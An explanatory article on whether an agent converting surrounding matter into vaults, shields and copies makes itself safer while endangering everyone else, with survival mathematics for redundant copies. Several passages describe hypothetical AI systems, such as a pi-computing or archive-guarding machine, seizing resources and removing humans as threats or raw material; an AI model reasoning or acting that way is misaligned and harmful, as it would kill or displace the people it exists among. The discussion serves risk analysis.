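# Expansion of a single agent by converting surrounding matter, and its effect on existential risk

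## What it means for one agent to expand, and whose risk is at stake

Matter conversion means turning existing matter into structures that serve one agent, such as computers, shields, spacecraft or copies of the agent. Researchers who study how anything could last for millions or billions of years see converted matter as a possible source of protection, while those who study the dangers of artificial intelligence see that a very capable machine could kill everyone else by converting the world in which it starts. Nobody has watched an agent convert a planet, so nearly all of this work is theoretical.

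### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system, such as a person, that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A river also reshapes the land around it, but it is not an agent because it does not choose what it does. An optimizing agent is an agent that picks whichever action has the best expected outcome by its own goals.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Nobody has a natural drive to file one, but people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of those aims.

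The same paper contains the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. An agent that wants to bring about almost anything in the next century is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the same final goal, reasons well, and has good technology and plenty of matter and energy. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's final goal can therefore make a fair guess at some of what it will pursue along the way. Bostrom claims only that this is likely for many goals in many situations, not that it holds for all possible agents.

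### Four meanings of "expansion"

The word "expansion" covers at least four different things, and an argument about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

An agent can gain control of more resources without physically changing them. For example, if it keeps rivals away from a moon and leaves the moon as bare rock, it has more resources to use later, though it has not converted any of them yet.

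An agent can also build itself a larger body. A computer that doubles its hardware in the same hall has more memory and processors, but a single fire can still reach all of it.

If the agent keeps a second copy in another city, no ordinary fire will destroy both. But separated copies can still face a common-mode risk, meaning a risk that destroys all copies or parts of an agent together. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives the example of copies that all live around one unstable star.

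Finally, an agent can surround itself with defenses, such as a radiation shield, a ring of interceptors or a wide belt of cleared ground. These may take far more matter than the agent they protect.

The agent's choice among the four matters greatly to anyone living nearby. A thousand copies of a suitcase-sized data store would fit in one warehouse, while a shield a thousand kilometers thick would use up the planet they live on.

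Several authors have sketched what the largest versions might look like. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, describes a planet-sized computer named Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. A shield around it would keep out radiation, and fusion reactors outside the shield would supply power. Zeus would have about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, so the whole Earth would not provide enough material to build it. Sandberg suggests taking the carbon from the cores of gas giants or from a star.

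In his second design, Uranos, intelligent life has converted the matter of a whole solar system into a swarm of separate structures that circle a sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The structures range from solar collectors hundreds of kilometers across to microscopic repair devices. Sandberg estimates that our own solar system has roughly 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg of available matter, excluding the Sun and all hydrogen and helium, which is about 30 times the Earth's mass. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes a related idea, computers built as shells around a star.

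The remaining form is the self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the matter it finds. It is attractive because the agent needs few resources to start. Bostrom points out that once the agent builds and launches one successful probe, that probe's descendants could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, provided that no other intelligent life already lives there.

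In terms of the four meanings, Zeus is a larger body with a defense around it. Probes are separated copies that also bring new resources under control. Uranos spreads its parts over a very wide orbit, but they all still depend on one star. These are all sketches of what known physics seems to allow, and Sandberg says nobody knows whether anyone could build his designs in practice.

### Why a fixed risk is fatal in the long run

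The case for expansion as protection starts from some simple arithmetic. The hazard rate of a thing, written µ, is the probability that something destroys it in the next unit of time, given that it has survived until then. Suppose µ is the same every year and lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − µ. The chance of surviving two years is (1 − µ)², and the chance of surviving t years is

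$$S(t) = (1-\mu)^t.$$

Since 1 − µ is less than 1, this number shrinks toward zero as t grows. Sandberg and Armstrong start from the result that a fixed risk per period, however small, makes death certain in the limit.

At a constant hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, an agent's chance of survival falls to one half after about 693 years and to roughly 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. If the agent is ten times safer, with a hazard rate of one in ten thousand, its chance of survival falls to one half after about 6,900 years and is still 37 percent after 10,000 years. After 100,000 years, however, it is again about 1 in 22,000. Making the agent ten times safer multiplies its life expectancy by ten, but its chance of survival still approaches zero over time.

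Sandberg and Armstrong think an agent cannot reduce the hazard rate of one body to zero, because any finite protective technology cannot protect against some random physical events, even if most of them are extremely improbable. They think the same is true of stored information and other valuable structures.

The conclusion depends on the risk being fixed. If the hazard rate keeps falling fast enough, the chance of survival can level off above zero. For example, something that faces a 10 percent risk in its first century, and half the previous century's risk in every century after that, has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever, because the product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on settles at about 0.81. (Real buildings and machines don't have hazard rates as tidy as a fixed or steadily halving one, since materials decay and wars come in clusters.) An agent that cares about the very distant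 future therefore has a reason to keep reducing its risk indefinitely, while an agent with a shorter horizon might be content with one good vault.

### An archive on an inhabited Earth

A single example helps keep the arguments distinct. An optimizing agent has only one final goal, which is to keep an archive intact for as long as possible. The archive is a fixed body of data, and it counts as intact while at least one complete and correct copy exists anywhere. At the start, the only copy is in a vault on an Earth with billions of people. For simplicity, every vault that holds a copy of the archive also holds a copy of the agent's software, so the two survive or perish together.

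The job has no end date and no budget. The agent neither dislikes people nor cares about them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, so a system clever enough to convert planets could care about nothing except some files, odd as that may seem. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not how likely anyone is to build this particular agent.

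The agent in the literature most similar to the archive agent is one that intrinsically cares only about what happens in some small volume of space, such as its home planet. Bostrom argues that even this agent would have instrumental reasons to collect resources from far outside that volume. The archive agent's goal is even more modest. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible needs matter to make them, but one copy of the archive already satisfies the archive agent, so it would expand only for safety.

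People are a hazard to this agent because they might bomb the vault, cut its power or shut it down. But at first they are also its only source of electricity and spare parts. Once the agent has its own machines to supply these, the danger people pose to it could outweigh their usefulness.

The two opposing claims can now be put in terms of the archive.

The security claim is that expansion makes the agent harder to destroy. More vaults, thicker shields and copies on other worlds all lower its hazard rate, and Bostrom mentions that extra resources could be used for backup systems and perimeter defenses.

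Expansion is said to be dangerous because the vaults and shields must be made from matter, and on an inhabited Earth other beings need that matter to live. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early example, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In 2012 Bostrom generalized the point, which other authors have since tried to make mathematically precise. He argued that a machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove potential threats. Humans might be threats, he notes, and "they certainly constitute physical resources".

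The 2012 paper's two claims are consistent because the first is about the agent's safety and the second is about everyone else's.

### The agent's risk and everyone else's

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. The second condition makes the category wider than extinction. As the review article *Extinction of the human species* points out, it also includes a collapse from which survivors never recover.

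In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or all of humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. A fatal car crash is personal and terminal, whereas an existential catastrophe is global and terminal. The destruction of a single agent, such as the archive agent, is also personal and terminal, unless the rest of the world has come to depend on that agent.

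Expansion can move the two risks in the same direction or in opposite ones. The table gives one made-up case for each combination.

| | Existential risk to everyone else falls | Existential risk to everyone else rises |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own risk falls** | The agent puts vaults in lifeless asteroids, deflects any asteroid that threatens the Earth, and leaves the Earth habitable | The agent turns the Earth's crust and oceans into vaults and shields |
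| **The agent's own risk rises** | The agent builds an asteroid defense for the whole Earth, and its many installations attract attackers | The agent tries to seize the Earth by force, rivals strike back, and the war threatens both sides |

The dispute is about the upper-right cell, where the agent gains exactly the security that the security claim promises, but the harm that the danger claim predicts also occurs. This harm would not show up in the agent's own hazard rate, which might fall from one in a thousand to one in a billion in either of the upper cells.

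Which cell applies depends partly on whether anyone can oppose the agent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. A singleton need not be large. Bostrom describes a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Such a machine could leave nearly all matter alone. An agent with powerful rivals could convert a good deal of matter and still be far from supreme, and the lower right cell is a danger mainly for that kind of agent.

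In his definition of existential risk, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, and an artificial agent that people built on Earth would seem to qualify. If the archive agent killed every human being and then guarded its files for a billion years, intelligent life from Earth would, on a literal reading, have survived. The outcome would then count as an existential catastrophe only under the second half of the definition, the loss of potential. Bostrom discusses similar outcomes under the heading "flawed realization", including a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, so that the world is rich and capable but there is arguably nobody in it to benefit. Endlessly guarding files that no one will read looks like a clear instance, though calling it one is a value judgment, as Bostrom says of the whole category.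 The definition also leaves out some possible victims. If the agent's probes reached a planet with intelligent inhabitants of its own, their deaths would not count as an existential catastrophe in this sense, because they do not come from Earth.

Bostrom says more generally in the same paper that something is a risk only by some standard of evaluation, and that one possible standard is a particular agent's preferences. By the archive agent's preferences, a scratched disk in the last remaining vault would be a disaster, while the death of everyone on Earth would matter only to the extent that it changed the chance of a disk being scratched.

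## Why more matter might make an agent safer

The security argument for expansion has four premises:

1. An agent faces hazards from nature, from rivals, from faults in its own parts, and from its ignorance of what is coming.
2. Matter can buy distance between copies, shielding, better prediction and the means to defeat rivals.
3. The safety gained is worth more to the agent than whatever it gives up to get the matter.
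4. Getting the matter does not add more danger than it removes.

Few people would dispute that agents face hazards. Whether the other three premises hold depends on the hazard, how far ahead the agent looks, and who else is around.

### Bradbury's claim and "there can be only one"

Robert Bradbury made a version of the argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of life extension and future technology. In *Long term hazard functions* (Bradbury, 2002), he recalled a talk from five years before, whose point was that the hazard function (the hazard rate over time) limits how long any intelligence can survive. He claimed that only a "distributed, replicated intelligence" could minimize it, because a single local disaster can destroy anything in one place.

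Bradbury cited a magazine's estimate that asteroids more than a kilometer wide should have hit the Earth about 440 times in 250 million years, or about once every 570,000 years. He thought everyday hazards were much worse. In a message that Smith (2002) quotes in *Re: AGING*, Bradbury estimated that a person who never aged would have a life expectancy of about 2,000 years at American accident rates, and that another century of safety improvements might raise it to 6,000. With a life expectancy of 2,000 years, a fatal accident in any given year is nearly 300 times as likely as a large asteroid impact. Most of the danger to a single body is therefore local, and a copy in the next town would remove much of it.

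Bradbury was arguing against the slogan "there can be only one", which he attributed to the writer Damien Broderick. In *RE: Long term hazard functions*, Broderick (2002) replied that he had claimed only that personal identity is more or less continuous and bounded. He was happy to accept backups, but in his analogy, copies are torches lit from one flame in a dark cave. More torches make darkness less likely, yet a conscious flame would still bitterly resent going out.

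The slogan had appeared on the list nine months earlier with a different meaning. Hack (2002), in *Re: Uploading*, took it from the film *Highlander* and suggested that if advanced minds run into hard physical limits, competition might leave only one of them. He also doubted that any technology could spread a mind out while keeping it the same entity, though he granted that Bradbury would be right if such a technology existed.

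The objection about identity applies only to some agents. An agent that wants its own experience to continue gains little from a twin on Mars, but the archive agent wants only that one correct copy of its files exists, and any copy will do. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents in general may have little reason to protect any particular body, since they can switch bodies or duplicate themselves.

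### What the extra matter costs

Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build backups and defenses, and to run more computers to work out the best use of the planet. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, thought such projects could easily take more than one planet's worth of matter. Since self-replicating probes would let the agent gather that matter with very little effort, a new layer of defense could be worth having even if it added much less safety than the last.

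It might seem that an agent that cares less about the distant future would eventually stop. Bostrom answers this in a footnote, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose the agent values anything t years away at a fraction dᵗ of its present value, where d is between 0 and 1. A probe launched at that time costs c and gathers resources worth r. Its value to the agent today is

$$d^{\,t}(r-c),$$

which is positive whenever r is greater than c, however large t is. Discounting shrinks the benefit and the cost together. (The delay between launching a probe and using what it gathers lowers r, but by a factor that doesn't grow with t.)

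The argument requires the returns from expansion (r) to stay above the resources it uses (c). If r falls steeply, c must fall too, and Bostrom expects it to. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack resource-efficient probes, and that agents that start late may find all accessible resources already taken.

The archive agent has no other use for matter, so it gives up no other pleasure or project by turning a ton of asteroid into a vault. For an agent like this, the main drawback of expanding is the danger it faces while doing so.

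### Six hazards

A small amount of extra matter would make an agent much safer from an asteroid impact. A second vault on another continent would survive many impacts, and telescopes can find an asteroid before it hits. Baum (2022) reports in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that astronomers have detected more than 90 percent of the large objects that come near the Earth, and that none of the known ones is heading for it. If they found one that was, proposals exist for spacecraft to push it aside. That would require a rocket program, which takes far less matter than converting a planet would provide.

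**The brightening Sun.** The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, until the Sun becomes too warm. Baum mentions that a civilization could block part of the sunlight or move the Earth outward, though by then it might be easier to live elsewhere. Either project would take a great deal of matter, but the warming is predictable, so the agent gains almost nothing by gathering it early.

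A nearby supernova can harm everything in a solar system at once, so vaults on different planets are all exposed. According to Baum, there are plausible ways to protect a civilization, but they need engineering on an astronomical scale. Of the natural hazards, supernovae give the strongest reason to build thick shields or keep copies around distant stars. But they are very rare, and data under a kilometer of rock is easier to protect than a living planet.

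In the exchange with Hack, Bradbury imagined a rival's small, dense weapon arriving at high speed from the Oort cloud, the remote shell of comets around the solar system. An agent in one place might have no time to make a backup, while an agent spread across the solar system would be hard to destroy completely. But a rival, unlike an asteroid, can search for the copies and build a weapon for each, so the agent's safety depends on how much matter it has compared with its rival.

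Building more vaults doesn't protect the archive agent from a software fault if they all run the same program. Suppose a date error makes the software erase its disks at the start of a certain year. A thousand vaults running that software would all erase their disks at the same time. The agent could instead use extra matter for disks that no program can erase, or for vaults that run separately written software, which is unlikely to have the same error.

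**Vacuum decay.** Some physical theories allow empty space itself to be metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances but could drop into a state of lower energy. Sen (2015), in *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday*, describes how a bubble of the new state could form by chance. The inside of the bubble saves energy in proportion to its volume, while its surface costs energy in proportion to its area. A bubble of radius R therefore has a net energy of

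$$-AR^3 + BR^2,$$

where A and B are positive constants. Once R is larger than B/A, the total is below zero and the bubble grows, with its wall approaching the speed of light. Nobody would see it coming. A shield would be useless, since the particles that make up the shield cannot exist inside the bubble.

Sen found that an agent could use matter to survive vacuum decay for longer by founding colonies far apart. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so colonies that start far enough apart will eventually lose all contact, and a bubble that destroys one typically cannot reach the others. The distances are around 10 billion light-years. To keep at least one colony in each region of that size, the number of colonies would have to grow eightfold about every 10 billion years, and eventually there would not be enough matter to found new ones. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*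 (2015) adds that if the bubble arrives while the colonies are still close together, it will most likely destroy them all. Spreading out therefore gives an agent extra time only if it already spans a good part of the observable universe.

The danger may not exist. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), whether the vacuum is stable in the standard theory of particles depends on the exact mass of the top quark, which physicists have not settled. If the vacuum is metastable, its expected lifetime is much longer than the present age of the universe. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) reached the same conclusion after correcting part of the calculation.

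### How little natural risk there is to remove

Large natural disasters are so rare that an agent with a short horizon gains little by guarding against them. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes could be, assuming it has stayed constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long corresponds to an annual risk of 1 in 870,000.

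Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might not be evidence of low risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested how much this selection bias matters, using several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If the natural risk were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would usually have done so quickly, and they would look back on a short history. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a long and almost fixed time to appear, which they find implausible.

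With these rates it is possible to say how much danger an agent should accept in order to escape natural hazards. Let p be the chance that gathering the matter gets the agent destroyed. Make the generous assumption that the agent, once it has expanded, faces no natural hazard at all, and that its other hazards stay the same. Over T years, expansion improves its chance of survival only if

$$p < 1-(1-\mu)^T.$$

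The table gives the largest p worth accepting for each of the three rates.

| Natural hazard rate per year | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1.1% | 68% |

Since the three rates are upper bounds, the true limits on p are probably lower. An agent that looks only a century ahead should not accept even a 1 percent chance of being bombed in order to escape asteroids and volcanoes.

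An agent that looks a million years ahead could accept a much larger danger if it had to choose now or never, but it can usually wait. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, waiting a century exposes it to about a 1 in 8,700 chance of destruction, so waiting is worthwhile if it makes the expansion safer by more than that. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Long term hazard functions*, suggested something similar about Bradbury's whole question. If the answer matters only after minds much better than ours exist, people may as well leave most of the thinking to them, although he believed that curiosity about such things often proves useful sooner.

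The bounds come from a species that, unlike a computer in a vault, lived in many places and needed no electricity. Baum objects that we can learn little from the long human record about how modern civilization would cope with natural disasters. His clearest example is a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859. Such storms did people almost no harm for most of history, but today they could damage power grids, and published estimates of their frequency range from once a century to once every 500 years. As long as the archive agent still depends on the public grid, its natural hazard could be far above 1 in 14,000.

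That gives the agent a good reason to want protected electronics, its own generators and a second site, all of which would fit on a few city blocks. The objection strengthens the case for acquiring the first small amounts of matter, but adds little to the case for taking a planet.

### When preparing for safety invites attack

People may be a greater danger to the agent than nature is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most conservative bound on the annual natural risk.

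An agent that gathers more matter to protect itself from people might provoke them to attack. Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) writes that policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. For example, one country builds missiles because it is afraid, and its neighbor responds by building its own. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with explaining how states with basically compatible goals can still end up at war.

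The archive agent could easily start such a spiral. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one toward it. Baum discusses this misuse, although he thinks anyone who wanted to do harm would have easier ways. He also describes a solar storm in 1967 that interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, leading US forces to suspect that the Soviet Union was jamming their radar before an attack. People could similarly mistake a new ring of interceptors for the start of a war. The agent might not foresee this. *Can the Security Dilemma Ever be Escaped?*, an essay from E-International Relations, reports Jervis's view that states can wrongly assume that others know they want only security.

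Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. By that standard, a sealed vault deep underground is a better choice than a fleet of fast interceptors, because the vault is hard to destroy and cannot hurt anyone. The agent can therefore lower its risk from people by choosing protection that they can inspect and recognize as harmless.

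The comparison with states fails if the agent's plans really do threaten people. Two frightened countries might make peace if each could see what the other wanted. But if people could read the archive agent's plans, they might find that it does intend to keep adding vaults until it needs the ground under their cities. Their fear would then be correct, and openness would make an attack more likely. Bradbury raised the same conflict when he told Hack that a society of advanced minds would have to outlaw both unlimited expansion and unlimited copying, since it could not let one mind take 99 percent of the available matter and energy.

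The fourth premise is most secure for a singleton, which has no rival to provoke. A weaker agent on an inhabited planet has more to fear from others, but preparing against them also makes it more likely to be attacked. Bostrom says that uncertainty about whether other powerful agents exist complicates the reasons for expansion in ways nobody fully understands. He also notes that even a singleton might hold back from some technologies if it doubted its own stability, because its parts could use them against it.

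Some uses of matter might be dangerous with no rival involved at all. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists whether the vacuum is metastable and, if so, whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Twenty replied. Their average probability for metastability was 45.6 percent, with answers spread from about zero to 95. On whether technology could trigger the decay, 11 of the 20 answered zero, several of them because the hot early universe or later natural events would already have done it. Five answered 90 percent or more. (The paper gives an average of 18.8 percent for this question, but five answers that high would by themselves put the average above 22, so the published figures do not fit together.)

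The physicists who thought a machine could trigger vacuum decay suggested that particle accelerators as wide as the Sun or artificial black holes might do it. Only an agent that had already converted a vast amount of matter could build such an accelerator. If these physicists are right, one experiment could destroy the agent, along with all its backups and everyone else within many billions of light-years.

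## How many copies an agent needs to survive

Given enough centuries, something will destroy both of two widely separated vaults before the agent can replace either one. Each additional vault makes this rarer. Sandberg and Armstrong worked out how fast the number of copies must grow for the agent to have some chance of lasting forever. If the copies fail independently, the number can grow very slowly.

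### The model

One model divides time into equal periods, such as centuries. In each period, every copy has the same probability µ of being destroyed, independently of the others. If at least one copy survives, the agent replaces all the lost ones before the next period. The agent is permanently destroyed only if it loses all N copies in the same period, which has probability µ^N in any given period. If µ is 0.1, this probability is 1 in 100 for two copies and 1 in a million for six.

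Let N(t) be the number of copies in period t. To last forever the agent has to get through every period, and the chance of that is

$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\mu^{N(t)}\right).$$

If the agent stops adding copies once it has a thousand, every later factor in the product is the same number just below 1, so the product shrinks to zero. The agent would probably last for an enormous time because its hazard rate is much lower than before, but that rate is still fixed.

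### Why logarithmic growth is enough

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that adding one copy per period is enough to give a nonzero chance of surviving forever. The paper's example uses hard drives that each have a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. If the owner keeps one drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, the data has a 28.9 percent chance of lasting forever.

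Sandberg and Armstrong found that far fewer copies are enough. They let the number of copies grow as log_a(t), the power to which a must be raised to give t. When a is 2, the number goes up by one each time t doubles. They proved that P is above zero whenever a lies between 1 and 1/µ.

1. A product of factors 1 − x, with every x between 0 and 1, stays above zero exactly when the x's add up to a finite number. So the agent has a chance of lasting forever if the sum of µ^N(t) over all periods is finite.
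2. Put N(t) = log_a(t). By the rules of logarithms,
$$\mu^{\log_a t}=t^{\log_a \mu}=t^{-s},\qquad s=\frac{\ln(1/\mu)}{\ln a}.$$
3. The sum of t^−s over all t is finite if s is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise, as a comparison with the area under the curve shows.
4. s is greater than 1 exactly when a is less than 1/µ.

The formula fails in the first period, because log_a(1) is zero and an agent with no copies is already dead. The number of copies must also be whole. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that rounding the logarithm down, or adding a bounded number of copies to it, leaves the result unchanged, so the agent can start with one copy and round down after that.

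If µ is 0.1, a must be less than 10, so an agent that adds a copy each time its age doubles has a chance of lasting forever, but one that adds a copy each time its age grows tenfold does not. Each tenfold increase in age multiplies the second agent's chance of survival by about 0.4, leaving it at about 0.4 percent after a million centuries. For Eubanks's unreliable drives, µ is 0.5 and a must be less than 2, so even adding a copy at every doubling would not be enough.

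### Vaults with a 10 percent risk per century

Suppose each of the archive agent's vaults has a 10 percent chance of destruction per century. With three vaults, the chance of losing all of them in a given century is 1 in 1,000. The agent survives 1,000 centuries with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

Now let the agent keep 1 + floor(log₂ t) vaults in century t, where "floor" means rounding down. It has one vault in the first century, two in the second and third, three from the fourth to the seventh, and so on. Its chance of lasting forever is

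$$0.9\times 0.99^{2}\times 0.999^{4}\times 0.9999^{8}\times\cdots\approx 0.88.$$

After a million centuries, which is 100 million years, it still has only 20 vaults.

Most of the 12 percent chance of failure comes from the first century, when the agent has a single vault. If it starts with three vaults and adds one at each doubling, its chance of lasting forever rises to about 99.9 percent. It would have 22 vaults after a million centuries. Building two more vaults at the start helps the agent far more than building thousands later.

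The agent also has to keep replacing what it loses. On average, a share µ of the copies disappears in each period and a share 1 − µ is left, so the agent must multiply its surviving copies by

$$R=\frac{N(t+1)}{(1-\mu)\,N(t)}.$$

A formula in Sandberg and Armstrong's paper has µ where it should have 1 − µ. With a 10 percent hazard (µ = 0.1), the printed formula would have the agent turn each surviving vault into about ten. The corrected factor approaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which means one new vault for every nine survivors. Their conclusion that the rate of copying stays bounded holds with either formula.

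Over a million centuries, almost all the vaults the agent built would be replacements. It would lose and rebuild about 1.9 million vaults, with no more than 20 standing at any time. If each one took a thousand tons of rock and metal and the agent recycled nothing, the total would be about 1.9 billion tons, roughly the mass of an asteroid a little more than a kilometer wide.

### When the hazard itself falls

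The agent might get better at building vaults, so that µ falls over time. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a hazard that falls as kt^−α, where k and α are positive constants. They rescale time so that the risk per unit stays constant, which means the units get longer as the hazard falls. They conclude that if α is less than 1, the number of copies must still grow with the logarithm of time.

An agent that replaces its losses every century needs only a fixed number of copies to have a chance of surviving forever, as long as that number is greater than 1/α. If the hazard in century t is kt^−α, the chance of losing all N copies in that century is k^N t^−αN, and the sum of these chances over all centuries is finite when αN is greater than 1. For example, suppose the hazard is 10 percent in the first century and falls with the square root of time, to 1 percent in century 100 and 0.1 percent in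 century 10,000. Here α is 1/2, so two copies are not quite enough, but an agent that keeps three has about a 99.7 percent chance of surviving forever.

The two answers differ because the rescaled unit keeps getting longer in ordinary time, so an agent that makes repairs once per unit repairs less and less often. Sandberg and Armstrong find that one extra copy is enough when α = 1, which fits the fixed-number rule better than it fits their rescaling.

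*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) uses a hazard of this shape in one version of its model of how long detectable signs of a technology last. The rate at which the signs end falls as a power of their age. The signs are compared with inventions and ideas, many of which disappear early, while those that become widespread tend to last. But a hazard that depends on age would help the archive agent less, because each replacement vault would start again at the high early rate. The fixed-number rule holds only if the hazard falls with the date, for old and new vaults alike.

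### Hazards that reach several copies at once

All of these results assume that the copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong call this a very hard problem in practice, and they treat partial dependence first. Suppose a fraction r of the copies always share one fate, while the rest are independent. With M copies in total, the chance of losing everything in a period is

$$\mu^{\,1+(1-r)M},$$

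because the linked copies count as one. If 90 percent of the vaults stand or fall together, 190 vaults are as safe as 20 independent ones. The agent needs more vaults, but logarithmic growth is still enough.

If the agent has to square the number of copies to get the same safety, the number grows as the square of a logarithm, which is still slow. If it needs exponentially more copies, the number grows roughly linearly. Sandberg and Armstrong also mention that large collections of backups might attract terrorists, so the risk would then rise with the number of sites.

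A common-mode risk that never shrinks is much worse. Suppose some event has a 0.0001 chance per century of destroying every vault at once. However many vaults the agent has, its chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is at most 0.9999^10,000, or just under 0.37. The table shows that adding vaults then improves the agent's chance of survival very little.

| Number of vaults | Chance of surviving 10,000 centuries, independent hazards only | The same, with a shared hazard of 0.0001 per century |
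|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% |
| 6 | 99% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 100% | 36.8% |

Going from six vaults to a thousand raises the agent's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. To improve its chance further, the agent has to reduce the hazard that all the vaults share.

Engineers face the same limit. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) reports that about a tenth of all failures typically come from a common cause, and that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. If a tenth of the archive agent's 10 percent hazard came from a common cause, its risk per century would fall from 10 percent with one vault to 1.8 percent with two and 1.07 percent with three, but no number of vaults could bring it below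 1 percent. To reduce shared failures, Jones recommends parts from different manufacturers and separate power, control and location.

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues describe a case of copies that were too close together. On September 11, 2001, a data center in New York was destroyed, and its work passed automatically to a backup site across the river. The backup worked, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped.

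In their own model, each extra copy multiplies the average time until all the data is gone by

$$\frac{c\,M}{R},$$

where M is the average time between faults in one copy, R is the time needed to repair a fault, and c is 1 for independent copies and smaller for linked ones. Using figures they take from a commercial disk (a fault every 1.4 million hours and a 20-minute repair), an independent copy multiplies the time by about 4 million. At the lowest value of c they think reasonable, it multiplies the time by only 10.

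Some of the danger comes from the copying system, which, in Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, might fail to notice a missing copy or replace it with a faulty one. Baker and colleagues calculated how much the first kind of error matters for a pair of disks. If nobody checks the disks for hidden damage, there is a 79 percent chance of losing the data within 50 years. Checking them three times a year reduces this to 0.8 percent without adding any disks. If the disks' faults are linked, with c at 0.1, the chance rises to 7.8 percent even with these checks.

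Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several independent management systems, each looking after its own group of copies, with a higher system to repair the managers. These systems would form a tree that slowly grows taller. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that outside events that could destroy the whole tree would still set a limit, and that the agent gains nothing by growing the tree beyond a certain size.

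### Bad centuries

A shared danger can also vary over time. A world war might put every vault at high risk in some centuries, while in others they would all be fairly safe. Two members of an online discussion list argued about this case in 2005, seven years before Sandberg and Armstrong's paper. In *RE: many worlds theory of immortality*, Papaioannou (2005) imagined a person whose copies double in number every period and share a hazard that takes a new random value each time. He concluded that death was certain, because the hazard could stay close to 1 for an arbitrarily long run. Mazer (2005), replying under the same title, objected that the more copies there are, the closer to 1 the hazard must come to destroy them all, and that nobody could know the answer without doing the math.

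The math is manageable if every hazard between 0 and 1 is equally likely in each period. The chance of losing all N copies in a period is then the average of p^N over all values of p, which is

$$\int_0^1 p^N\,dp=\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

If the copies keep doubling, these chances have a finite sum, and the person lasts forever with a probability of about 21 percent. So Mazer was right in this case, but Papaioannou would be right if the distribution had enough weight very close to 1.

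By the same formula, if copies share a hazard that varies evenly between 0 and 1, logarithmic growth is no longer enough to give the agent a chance of lasting forever, and neither is adding one copy per period. An agent with 20 copies loses them all in one period in 21 under this hazard, compared with about one in a million under a fixed hazard with the same average, 0.5. If the number of copies grows with the square of time, the agent has a 27 percent chance of lasting forever. Logarithmic growth is enough again if the shared hazard can never exceed some ceiling below 1. For a ceiling of 0.9, a little more than 131 copies after a million periods would be enough.

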